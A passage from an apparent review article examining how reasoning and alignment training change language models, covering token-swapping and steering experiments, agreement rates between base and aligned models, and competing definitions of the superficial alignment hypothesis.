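| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base into RLVR text | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

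Replacing 38 of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's tripled its accuracy on AIME 2024, matching SimpleRL. Replacing 29 of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's removed the whole gain. The DAPO model needed more swaps in both directions, as one would expect from its larger gain, but they made up at most about a tenth of the answer.

This outcome follows partly from the rule itself. In the forward experiment, the mixture never differs from the RLVR model by more than $\varepsilon$ at any position, because the RLVR model takes over wherever the gap is larger. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, the mixture would be the RLVR model, and the accuracy would match by construction. The experiment shows how few swaps are needed, and that the small differences left at thousands of other positions don't add up to a noticeable loss of accuracy.

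The capped runs are more informative because the base model has to continue without help once it reaches the limit on swaps. Accuracy rose steadily as that limit increased, and even the first few swaps brought a measurable gain. In the reverse experiment, accuracy fell just as gradually. The gain from RLVR therefore seems to come from many separate decisions throughout the answer, each making a correct solution a little more likely.

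Meng and colleagues found that most of the base model's substitutes were reasonable words, seemingly interchangeable with the originals, but they still led to wrong solutions. This could mean that the RLVR model's exact wording matters, or that the model performs worse when continuing text it would not have written. On AIME 2025, swapping base tokens into SimpleRL's text left accuracy slightly below the base model's own 5.3%, which hints that mixing two models lowers accuracy by itself. The mixture beat the RLVR model in two cases, both also on AIME 2025, scoring over 14% against SimpleRL's 12.7% and over 33% against the DAPO model's 32%. All three differences are small for a benchmark with only 30 problems.

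They also tried to use the finding to improve training, by multiplying each token's score by a weight that depended on how much recent updates had changed the distribution at that position. Giving more weight to the tokens changing most raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three contests from 42.5% to 45.1%, and giving more weight to those changing least raised it to 44.9%. Since opposite weightings helped about equally, this experiment gives no reason to think training should concentrate on the strongly changed tokens.

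### One-token takeovers by a larger reasoning model

Shen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the reasoning model was also much larger. The base model writes the solution, and Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, supplies a single token wherever the disagreement score $s_t$ (the cross-entropy between the two models) passes two tests:

$$s_t > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad s_t > \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W} s_{t-i}.$$

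The threshold $\tau$ is set so that a chosen fraction of the scores in a separate set of solutions fall above it. The other test requires the score to stand out from those at the last $W$ positions, which stops the models from switching back and forth through a passage where every score is high. The factor $\lambda$ is the average of the scores above the threshold divided by the average of all scores.

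The table shows results averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to AIME. Accuracy is the share of attempts that are correct, and Pass@8 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

| Model | Tokens from the 8B model | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | none | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B base with takeovers | about 4% | 29.1 | 61.4 |
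| Qwen3-0.6B base with takeovers | about 13% | 52.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B reasoning | none | 43.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base | none | 30.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base with takeovers | about 6% | 43.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base with takeovers | about 16% | 62.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B reasoning | none | 64.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B reasoning | all | 78.1 | 87.3 |

Shen and colleagues report that takeovers at about 4% of tokens recover 91% of the Pass@8 gap between the 0.6-billion-parameter base model and the reasoning model of the same size. Pass@8 requires only one success in eight attempts, so an unreliable model can still score well. The same takeovers recover about 53% of the gap in accuracy. The first few per cent of tokens taken over helped most, and at 7% to 8% the base model caught up with the reasoning model on Pass@8.

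Many of these takeovers start a check. In one problem, team A scored 4 goals in the first half of a match and team B scored 2 fewer. In the second half, team A scored a quarter as many goals as team B, and team B scored four times its first-half total. Alone, the base model took a quarter of team B's first-half goals, which gave team A half a goal, and reached a total of 13.5. With takeovers, Qwen3-8B inserted tokens such as "Hmm" and "Wait" where the wording was ambiguous. The base model then read the sentence correctly and wrote the digits of the final sum, 6 + 10 = 16, itself.

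Planning tokens made up a third of all takeovers, about 17 times their share of ordinary text. The classifier counted the other two-thirds as execution, so the larger model did more than plan.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether any tokens from a stronger model would help as much. When Qwen3-8B wrote a random 25% of the tokens, accuracy reached 26.4 and Pass@8 reached 55.2. When it wrote the first 25% instead, accuracy was 25.7 and Pass@8 was 58.4. Both results are worse than those from takeovers at about 4% of tokens, chosen by disagreement. The choice of position therefore matters a lot, and a good start isn't enough. The experiments on RLVR models had no such comparison.

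The difference in size is harder to deal with. Qwen3-8B has about thirteen times as many parameters as the smaller base model, so its tokens may reflect knowledge that reasoning training would never give a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The table suggests this too, since the small base model with takeovers at 13% of tokens beats the reasoning model of its own size, 52.4 to 43.4. The experiment therefore shows how far a small model can get with occasional help from a better one, but not how much of that help comes from reasoning training.

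Another test used two models of the same size. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model distilled into the same base, took over at about 20% of positions. This recovered about 91% of the Pass@8 gap, so even without a difference in size, a base model can do most of what its reasoning version does with help at a minority of tokens. The share of positions taken over is higher than for the RLVR models, which again fits the finding that supervised training changes more positions.

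### Steering instead of swapping

A swapped token comes from another model, so some skill could come with it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, avoid this by having the base model choose every token itself, after an adjustment to its internal activations (the numbers that its layers compute on the way to a prediction). Their method has three steps:

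1. Collect sentences from a reasoning model's answers and sort them into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder finds the groups from the reasoning model's activations, and a language model then names them.
2. For each kind, learn one vector to add to the base model's activations about a third of the way through its layers. Training chooses the vectors so that, wherever the two models disagree, the base model becomes more likely to pick the reasoning model's token. A further small network sets how strongly to apply the vector.
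3. Let the base model write. Wherever its top token differs from the reasoning model's, use the reasoning model's activations to identify the kind of step, add that vector, and let the base model choose the token.

The steering experiment covered nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning alone, four by distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, by supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, and MATH500, the harder set. "Recovered" is the share of the gap between base and reasoning model that steering closes.

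| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K: base, steered, reasoning | Recovered | MATH500: base, steered, reasoning | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 69.5, 95.5, 97.2 | 94% | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 69.4, 78.4, 97.6 | 32% | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 69.7, 77.9, 97.9 | 29% | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 | 14% |

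Across all model sizes and three problem sets, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained only by reinforcement learning. For these pairs, it acted on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% of the gap recovered for supervised distillation, but their detailed results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

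They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already carry out, whereas distillation teaches new steps. A dozen or so vectors could hardly contain the answers to the test problems, so the base model must have supplied most of the reasoning.

Control tests on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs show that the method depends on which kind of step it chooses, which vectors it uses and where it steers. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for each pair. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the base model worse than it was without steering. Steering at random positions also made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse, but it still recovered 28% of the gap for the 32-billion-parameter model.

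The conclusion about distillation is less secure, because Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could come from the way they found their vectors. One of their distilled pairs is the Llama-3.1-8B pair that Shen and colleagues also tested. On that pair, steering recovered essentially nothing, while inserting the reasoning model's tokens at about 20% of positions recovered most of the Pass@8 gap. The two figures use different measures and problem sets, but a difference this large suggests that the base model could do much of the reasoning when given the right tokens, and that the vectors failed to elicit those tokens. A distilled model may use more varied and specific phrases than a dozen vectors can reproduce.

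In all of these experiments, the reasoning model processes the text at every step, even where it writes nothing, and its distribution or activations determine where the base model gets help. A base model that could produce every step of a solution but didn't stop to check at the right points would still fail without the reasoning model. The base model may have most of the individual skills, but training added the reasoning model's ability to use them at the right time.

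### When training overturns a confident prediction

Nudging would avoid the need for a large trained model by intervening only where the base model is uncertain. This can work for reasoning only if training mostly changes predictions the base model was unsure about.

SimpleRL's strong changes were mostly at positions where the base model's entropy was high. But *Sparse but Critical* reports that DAPO's strong changes covered a wide range of entropy, including some positions where the base model had been confident. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison, the looser bound of 0.28 produced a larger share of changes at confident positions than the bound of 0.2.

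In an invented example, a base model reaches the end of a calculation and gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.90, "Wait" 0.08 and "But" 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The JS divergence is about 0.24, well above the 0.1 that Meng and colleagues treat as a large change. "Wait" was the base model's second choice, so the position counts as marginal. Nudging with the recommended threshold of 0.3 or 0.4 would leave "Therefore" in place, because its base probability of 0.90 is far above the threshold, and the model would not check its calculation.

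Reinforcement learning rarely gives the top rank to a token that had almost no probability in the base model. The trained model's top token had a base probability below 0.01 at only about 5% of DAPO's strongly changed positions, and at almost none of SimpleRL's. Even when the base model gives its own top token a probability of 0.90, as in the example, the token that training later prefers can still have a base probability above 0.01. Meng and colleagues add that the rare large promotions may matter disproportionately, since the better-performing models made more of them.

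The base model's uncertainty is still a useful guide to where takeovers help. When Shen and colleagues based the takeovers on the base model's entropy alone, they recovered most of the large model's Pass@8 with few insertions. But their base model was very small and had probably learned too little to be confident about how to approach a hard problem. A larger base model may be confidently wrong more often, in which case an uncertainty rule would miss more of its errors.

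Nudging would need a threshold above 0.90 to catch the invented "Therefore", and the small model would then also replace many tokens that the base model had right. Fei and colleagues got strong results only with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. A rule based on disagreement would catch the error directly, but a reasoning model would have to read every token. A developer who already has a reasoning model as large as the base model could more simply run it alone. A small reasoning model could read the tokens with much less compute, provided that it disagrees with the base model in the right places. The method in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* intervenes at the start of sentences, where it would replace "Therefore" with "Wait" however sure the base model was.

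## What a high agreement rate leaves out

Llama 2's base model ranks the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions, which sounds as if the two would write nearly the same answers. In a 200-token answer, though, the other 22.3% comes to about 45 positions where the base model, decoding greedily, would have picked something else. To write the whole answer itself, it would have to match the chat model at all 200. If the positions were independent of one another, the chance of that would be

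$$0.777^{200} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-22}.$$

Under the same assumption, the base model would match the aligned model for three or four tokens on average before first choosing a different one. Counting marginal positions as matches raises the agreement rate to 92.2% and the chance of a perfect copy to about one in eleven million.

### Positions are not independent

The exponent in that result depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose the base model matches 99% of tokens in half of the answers and 56.4% in the other half. The average is still 77.7%, but the base model would match every token in about 13% of the first group, or nearly 7% of all answers. This invented split is extreme, but any variation between answers raises the true figure above $10^{-22}$.

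Disagreements also cluster within an answer. They are more common near the beginning of chat answers and, in reasoning models, at the beginnings of sentences. At the same agreement rate, more clustering means longer stretches without disagreements.

Engineers also assume that tokens are independent when they use a small model to speed up a large one. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) had a small model draft a few tokens at a time. The large model then checked the draft all at once and kept the tokens before the first one it rejected. They predicted the speed-up from the average acceptance rate as if tokens were independent, and called this an approximation. Some predictions were close (3.2 times faster predicted, 3.4 measured) and others weren't (2.5 predicted, 1.7 measured), partly because of this assumption and partly because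 of differences in the software. Their drafts were at most seven tokens long, and the error from assuming independence can be much larger over 200 tokens.

A perfect copy is a harsh test, though. If a chat model gave each of its own top tokens a probability of 0.9, sampling from it would reproduce its greedy answer less than once in a billion attempts. So the arithmetic shows that 77.7% agreement doesn't mean nearly identical answers, but not that the base model's answers would be worse, or that the base model lacks the knowledge in the chat model's answers.

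### Divergences add up exactly

KL divergence can be added up over a whole answer without assuming independence. Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer $y$ is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over the answers that the aligned model would write gives the chain rule:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{align}}(y \mid q)\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(y \mid q)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim P_{\text{align}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{align}}(\cdot \mid x_t)\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)\Big].$$

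Each term is the ordinary per-token divergence, averaged over the texts the aligned model might have written up to that point.

A two-token answer is enough to check this by hand. Suppose the aligned model starts with "Sure" 80% of the time and "The" 20%, while the base model starts with "Sure" 10% of the time and "The" 90%. After "Sure", the aligned model writes an exclamation mark 90% of the time and a comma 10%, while the base model writes an exclamation mark 60% of the time and a comma 40%. After "The", both models write "capital" half the time and "answer" half the time.

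| Answer | Probability in aligned model | Probability in base model | Term in the KL sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure! | 0.72 | 0.06 | 1.789 |
| Sure, | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.055 |
| The capital | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.150 |
| The answer | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.150 |

The four terms sum to 1.54. Computing the divergence token by token gives the same total. The divergence is 1.363 at the first position. At the second, it is 0.226 after "Sure" and zero after "The". The aligned model writes "Sure" 80% of the time, so the second position adds 0.8 × 0.226 = 0.181, which brings the total to 1.54.

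Modest divergences therefore become large totals. An average of 0.25 per token is less than half the divergence at the full stop in the Australia example, which counted as unshifted. Over 200 tokens it adds up to 50, and the aligned model would then typically give its own answer a probability about $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$, times higher than the base model does. The falling curves that Lin and colleagues measured slow this growth, but the total stops growing only where the divergence reaches zero. (Adding up the values on those curves would give only a rough estimate, because they follow a single greedy answer to each question and the chain rule averages over sampled ones.)

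A large total difference across tokens means that the two models would rarely write the same answers. It doesn't show whether the difference matters, because the total counts changes to greetings along with changes to facts.

### Models of very different ability also agree

A high agreement rate would be better evidence of equal ability if models of unequal ability agreed much less. Speculative decoding provides data on this, because its speed depends on how often a small model correctly guesses a large one's next token. With greedy decoding, the acceptance rate is the share of positions where the two models have the same top token. Leviathan and colleagues measured this rate on text the larger model had written, just as the replay uses answers the aligned model had written.

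| Larger model, which wrote the text | Smaller model | Task | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | LaMDA, 8 billion | dialogue | 75% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | LaMDA, 100 million | dialogue | 61% |
| T5-XXL, 11 billion | T5-small, 77 million | translation | 75% |
| T5-XXL, 11 billion | T5-small, 77 million | summarizing news | 65% |
| GPT-like model, 97 million | GPT-like model, 6 million | unprompted text | 88% |
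| T5-XXL, 11 billion | bigram model | summarizing news | 23% |

The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA matches a model seventeen times its size almost as often as Llama 2's base model matches its chat version. Even a bigram model, essentially a lookup table that uses only the previous token, is right nearly a quarter of the time on news summaries.

Much of any text is easy to predict. Once a sentence has reached "the United", most models will agree on what follows. *Byte Language Models* (2026), which studies models that read text byte by byte, reports that small models agree with large ones at high rates where the large model finds the text most predictable. But predictability doesn't fully explain agreement. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) had a 1.1-billion-parameter model draft tokens for Llama-2-7B-Chat to accept or reject, and found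 a consistently negative but weak correlation between entropy and acceptance. Chat had the highest entropy of the task types tested and also the highest acceptance rate. Lin and colleagues used chat answers, which may just be a kind of text on which models agree easily.

Reasoning models show most clearly that two models can agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in ability. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two models from DeepSeek's R1 family, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 7.6 million tokens written by the larger one. The two models' top tokens differed at only 10.8% of positions. Yet the small model averaged 10% on three hard benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science, while the large one averaged 50%. The paper attributes most of this gap to "cumulative errors", in which a few crucial differences start the small model on another line of reasoning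 and it then drifts further from the large model's.

Agreement also varied with the type of question, from 93.2% in mathematics to 79.8% in question answering. Both models learned from the same stronger model's chains of reasoning, which probably makes them agree more than two unrelated models would. But the models in each of Lin and colleagues' pairs are also related, since they share all of their pretraining.

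Smaller models can also agree on most tokens and still score very differently. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) found that the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions in the same family agreed on 91% to 94% of top tokens in solutions to mathematics problems. On Fu and colleagues' benchmarks, the 7-billion version averaged 28%, almost three times the small model's score. Agreement was lowest on words such as "wait" and "however", at about 75%, and above 93% on numbers and operators. So the small model usually writes the right digit once the calculation is set up, but is less reliable about when to stop and reconsider.

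A model can also reach agreement rates like these without reasoning training. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, a small base model agreed with a much larger reasoning model at 70% to 80% of positions over most of an answer, a range that includes the 77.7% for Llama 2.

### Which disagreements change the answer

Fu and colleagues also tested whether each disagreement changed the meaning of the sentence. They had the large model finish the sentence twice, once from each model's token, and had a third model compare the results. They classed a difference such as "Let's" and "Let us" as neutral, and one that changed the meaning as divergent. In one divergent case, the large model was about to note that a sum was hard and rewrite it, while the small model started on the number immediately. About 46% of the disagreements were divergent, or 4.9% of all tokens.

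They then trained a small network to detect divergent tokens as the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote, and to have the large model write those tokens instead. The large model supplied between 11% and 15% of the tokens, and the average score rose from 10% to 46%. Which tokens differ matters much more than how many. When they trained the network to catch every difference, including neutral ones, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 55% to 40%, even though the large model wrote slightly more of the text.

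This result makes the token-swapping experiments on base and reasoning models harder to interpret. In R2R, a small share of borrowed tokens closed most of a gap that came from size, but this doesn't show that the 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the large model's ability. Likewise, if an equally small share of borrowed tokens closes a gap that came from training, that can't by itself show that the base model already had the ability.

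A proper control for Lin and colleagues' count would be to replay Llama-2-7b-chat's answers through a much smaller base model, or one from another developer. Their three pairs don't provide this control because each compares a base model with its own aligned version. If an unrelated small model matched 61% of the tokens, as the smallest LaMDA did with the largest, then only about 17 points of the 77.7% would be evidence of anything specific to Llama 2. If it matched 30%, the original interpretation would look much stronger.

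Without that control, the percentage can't show that a base model is as capable as its aligned version. The argument from particular tokens, such as the Chihuahua example, doesn't depend on how many commas the models agreed on. Nor do the tests in which base models, after seeing a few solved problems, did almost as well on school mathematics as their aligned versions. Those tests measure ability directly, so their results would hold even if the agreement rate were 50%.

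### What the base rank hides

A token can remain the most likely while its probability changes a great deal, as at the full stop in the Australia example. Suppose alignment raises a top token's probability from 0.4 to 0.95 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.70, more than at the marginal "artists" position in the Superman answer. If an answer had ten such positions, the token count would show no change, but a sampled base model would write all ten top tokens about once in ten thousand attempts, and the aligned model about six times in ten.

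Comparing tokens by rank can also exaggerate how much two models differ. Meng gives the example of two models that split their probability between the same two tokens, one 0.51 to 0.49 and the other 0.49 to 0.51. Their top tokens differ although their distributions overlap by 98%. In the mathematics solutions, when the temperature was raised from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of tokens sampled from the small model that matched the large model's top choice fell from 91.7% to 83.6%, but the overlap between the distributions fell only from 92.7% to 91.5%. Some of the 22.3% of positions where Llama 2's top tokens differ are probably near-ties, so the count of disagreements may overstate the change there while the count of agreements understates it elsewhere.

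West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a real case of alignment strengthening a preference the base models already had. They asked the Llama 3.1 base models and four aligned versions of each for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from every model. The base models chose 7 slightly more often than any other number. The aligned models chose it far more often, and Meta's own aligned version chose it most of the time. Since 7 ranks first before and after alignment, a comparison by rank would probably mark the position as unshifted. Yet the aligned models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread on a standard statistical measure.

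For this task, alignment changed the shape of the base model's distribution as well as its sharpness. If it had only sharpened the distribution, a higher sampling temperature should have undone the change. West and Potts raised the temperature of the aligned 8-billion-parameter models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers those models produced were still less evenly spread than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

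When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, every model came closer to an even spread, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four aligned versions were more even than the base model. The aligned models did this partly by avoiding repeats. Their sequences most often contained no repeated numbers, while the base models' sequences most often contained three, as truly random sequences do.

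An opponent can exploit a model's predictability. In a game of hide and seek, West and Potts used a seeker that read the model's next-token probabilities and looked in the likeliest spot. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds, against about 86% for a perfectly random player. Meta's aligned version escaped in 31%. At rock paper scissors, against a similar opponent, the base model lost 49.4% of rounds and the aligned one 67.1%. Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities, so these scores measure predictability more than how the models would do against people. Supervised fine-tuning alone generally hurt performance less than the full alignment recipes.

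There is less evidence on creative writing. People compared short poems by three 70-billion-parameter models on four everyday topics, with five poems per model on each. They judged the base model's poems the most original every time and never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences matched pleasantness more closely than originality. This is a plausible reason for the narrowing, since many alignment methods train on such preferences, but twelve small comparisons can't establish much more than that.

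Lake and colleagues found that a chat model can make up for some lost variety by covering several views in one long answer, but it can't do this when the answer is a single random number or hiding place. These results refute the idea that alignment did nothing at unshifted positions. They don't show that alignment added knowledge, and the number task suggests it didn't, since the aligned models exaggerated a preference the base models already had. Lin and colleagues' other two measures do register such changes, but their headline figures use only rank.

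### Agreement after a borrowed opening

In the replay, the base model reads the aligned model's opening before it predicts the later tokens, so an average over a long answer mostly measures how well it continues that opening. The base model can be very unlikely to write the opening itself without this affecting the average much. If it gave "Thank you for asking! The" a probability of one in 100,000, a thousand sampled answers would probably not include that opening, but 95% of the later tokens in the replay could still be unshifted.

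The claim by Lin and colleagues that base models behave like aligned ones after a suitable prefix therefore depends heavily on the prefix. The preceding text can matter a great deal. Gemma 2 27B scored 6.7% on school word problems when given only the question and 82.6% when first shown four solved examples. Agreement after an aligned opening is evidence of what a base model can do with helpful text before it, similar to the second score. A user who types only a question into the base model gets something closer to the first.

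The opening of a response can also reveal part of the answer, as the breed's name did for the Chihuahua's weight. Mistral-7B-Instruct's false answer about Facebook's name began with "No", and a base model given that opening will probably go on to deny the change too. Most of the later tokens could then be unshifted, even though the base model had learned the right answer.

The opening "Thank you for asking! The" doesn't give away the answer, since it fits any breed of dog equally well. To check a particular fact, one could give the base model several such openings and see whether it names the same breed, or the same company, after each.

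## Is alignment superficial? Five definitions and the evidence for each

A high agreement rate can support the claim that alignment is superficial only if the word has a definite meaning, and researchers have used it in at least five ways:

1. Alignment teaches a model which format to answer in, while nearly all its knowledge and ability come from pretraining. This is the original hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues.
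2. Alignment changes few tokens, and those are mostly stylistic. Lin and colleagues measured this.
3. A correction to the base model's output layer reproduces the effect of alignment. Chen and colleagues tested how far this holds.
4. A few training examples already bring a model to the best score it can reach on a task. Some critics read the original hypothesis this way.
5. A short computer program is enough to adapt a base model to a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed this definition.

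The same training can be superficial by one definition and not by another. Suppose developers trained a model to answer every question in French. Nearly every token in its answers would shift, so the change would be deep by token count. But if the base model already knew French, it would have learned only a format, and a program could imitate the change with little more than the instruction "Answer in French". The reverse happened in Mistral-7B-Instruct's false answer about Facebook's name, where the change was in a single token and was unrelated to format.

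### Format and knowledge

The original hypothesis is about where a model's knowledge comes from, so one way to test it is to teach a model something new after pretraining. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) collected 100 news events that happened after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is.

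They compared the base model with a version they had fine-tuned on 2,700 older questions, many of which needed several steps. Each model then received the new facts through further fine-tuning or in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model received the facts | Direct, base | Direct, tuned | Two-step, base | Two-step, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
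| Fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| The event in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

Fine-tuning on the 100 news items raised the base model's score on the direct questions from 8 to 65, so models can learn facts after pretraining. This is only weak evidence against the original hypothesis that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, which allows for some later learning and covers far more knowledge than these items. The fine-tuning also used the same direct questions, so the score of 65 partly reflects memorization.

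In the row with the event in the prompt, the base model answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of its failures. When Raghavendra and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on LIMA's general chat examples, it scored 58% on the direct questions and 48% on the two-step ones. Learning to answer like an assistant therefore accounts for about 14 of the 37 points that separate the base and tuned models on two-step questions. The rest seems to come from practice at answering in steps.

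A model may also represent something correctly and still give the wrong answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their aligned versions. Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, and checked them against the models' own answers. The probes identified whether a negated statement was true nearly every time in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and alignment training corrected their answers.

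This fits the idea that alignment brings out knowledge from pretraining, but turning a wrong verdict into a right one is hard to describe as a change of format. Laubrock also found that, on average, alignment made models' answers worse when they judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not.

### The argument from shared tokens

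Lin and colleagues go from token agreement to the superficial alignment hypothesis quickly. Written out in full, the argument needs several steps:

1. When a base model reads an aligned model's answer, it ranks the same token first at most positions.
2. At those positions, it already had the knowledge and ability that the token required.
3. The tokens at the other positions are mostly stylistic.
4. Stylistic tokens add no knowledge or ability to an answer.
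5. So pretraining supplied nearly all the knowledge and ability in the answer.
6. Training that adds no knowledge or ability is superficial.
7. So alignment is superficial.

The replay experiments establish the agreement in step 1, at least for the small chat models from 2023 that Lin and colleagues tested. They also partly support the claim that the other tokens are mostly stylistic.

Agreement between the base and aligned models is weaker evidence for step 2. In the Chihuahua example, it shows that the base model already had the knowledge, but models of very different ability can also agree on about nine tokens in ten.

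The argument fails at step 4. Words such as "let's" and "Wait" contain no facts, but swapping a few such tokens into a base model's text can greatly raise its accuracy on hard mathematics. Step 4 is much more plausible if it covers only knowledge, since "Thank you for asking!" gives a model no information about dogs. With that restriction, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that pretraining supplied most of the facts in these models' ordinary chat answers.

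Step 6 is a choice of definition, and the choice is not obvious. Training a model to refuse to help with a poisoning adds no knowledge and might change only the first few tokens of the answer. For anyone concerned with safety, it is still one of the most important things training can do.

### The output layer as a boundary

Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling tokens, without changing how it relates tokens to one another. They therefore put the boundary at the output layer. A correction there recovered the safety gains of alignment but only part of the gains in mathematics and truthfulness. Success on this test is more informative than failure, because the frozen layers must have supplied everything a successful correction uses, while an ability that isn't recovered might still be there in a form the output layer can't use.

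Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to knowledge that a linear map can read. They add that the correction isn't small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a backbone that produces 4,096 numbers at each position, it has about 410 million entries, or 6.6 billion bits at 16 bits each. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3 7B, a newer OLMo model, on school mathematics, other methods got higher accuracy from much shorter programs.

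Laubrock's results also suggest that alignment can change a model's computation well before the output layer while leaving most of what the model represents intact. He joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, using two models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The changes that made the models worse at recognizing AI-written text were mostly in the early layers. The changes that repaired their handling of the truth of negated statements were in the middle layers.

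### Whether a few examples are enough

Zhou and colleagues predicted that a rather small set of examples should "sufficiently" tune a base model. Raghavendra and colleagues test a stricter claim, that a small number of examples can saturate performance, meaning that further examples bring no improvement. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

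$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 5, for illustration, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. The factor would be the same from 100 examples to 1,000 as from 1,000 to 10,000. The law must eventually break down because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but within the tested range, accuracy kept rising with more data.

The kind of example mattered too. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math word problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their responses using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's response 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's 0.24% of the time.

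This is a serious problem for the evidence behind the original hypothesis, which relied heavily on such preferences. A judge that prefers chatty wrong answers to terse correct ones will make a small set of chat examples look sufficient for alignment. The problem varies by task, since GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model on the multi-step questions.

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on LIMA's examples raised its accuracy on word problems only from 0.037 to 0.058 and made it less safe. The share of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The model had become more willing to answer, and the examples included few refusals.

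Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 or all of the available examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. This fits the hypothesis for style but contradicts the saturation claim for accuracy. They interpret the result as a sign that models gain ability after pretraining, "or learn to apply it effectively". Their experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations, because making an existing ability reliable may also take thousands of examples. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning.

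Lambert has a different complaint. He largely accepts that the base model sets the final model's potential, and he calls the rest of training "elicitation", meaning that it extracts and amplifies useful behaviours the base model already has. In one of his examples, OLMoE Instruct's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when the Allen Institute changed only the later stages of training.

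Lambert says the original paper gets "important intuitions right but for the wrong reasons". A few thousand examples can raise a model's chat benchmark scores a lot, but the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He also rejects the word "superficial". A base model trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems learns to write long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of other reasoning tests. Even if this is elicitation, it greatly changes what the model does.

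### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a length, the amount of information one must add to a base model to make it good at a task.

A task $T$ has possible inputs $x$, possible outputs $y$, a probability distribution $p$ over inputs and a scoring function $S(x, y)$. For word problems, $S$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

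$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[S(x, P(x))\big].$$

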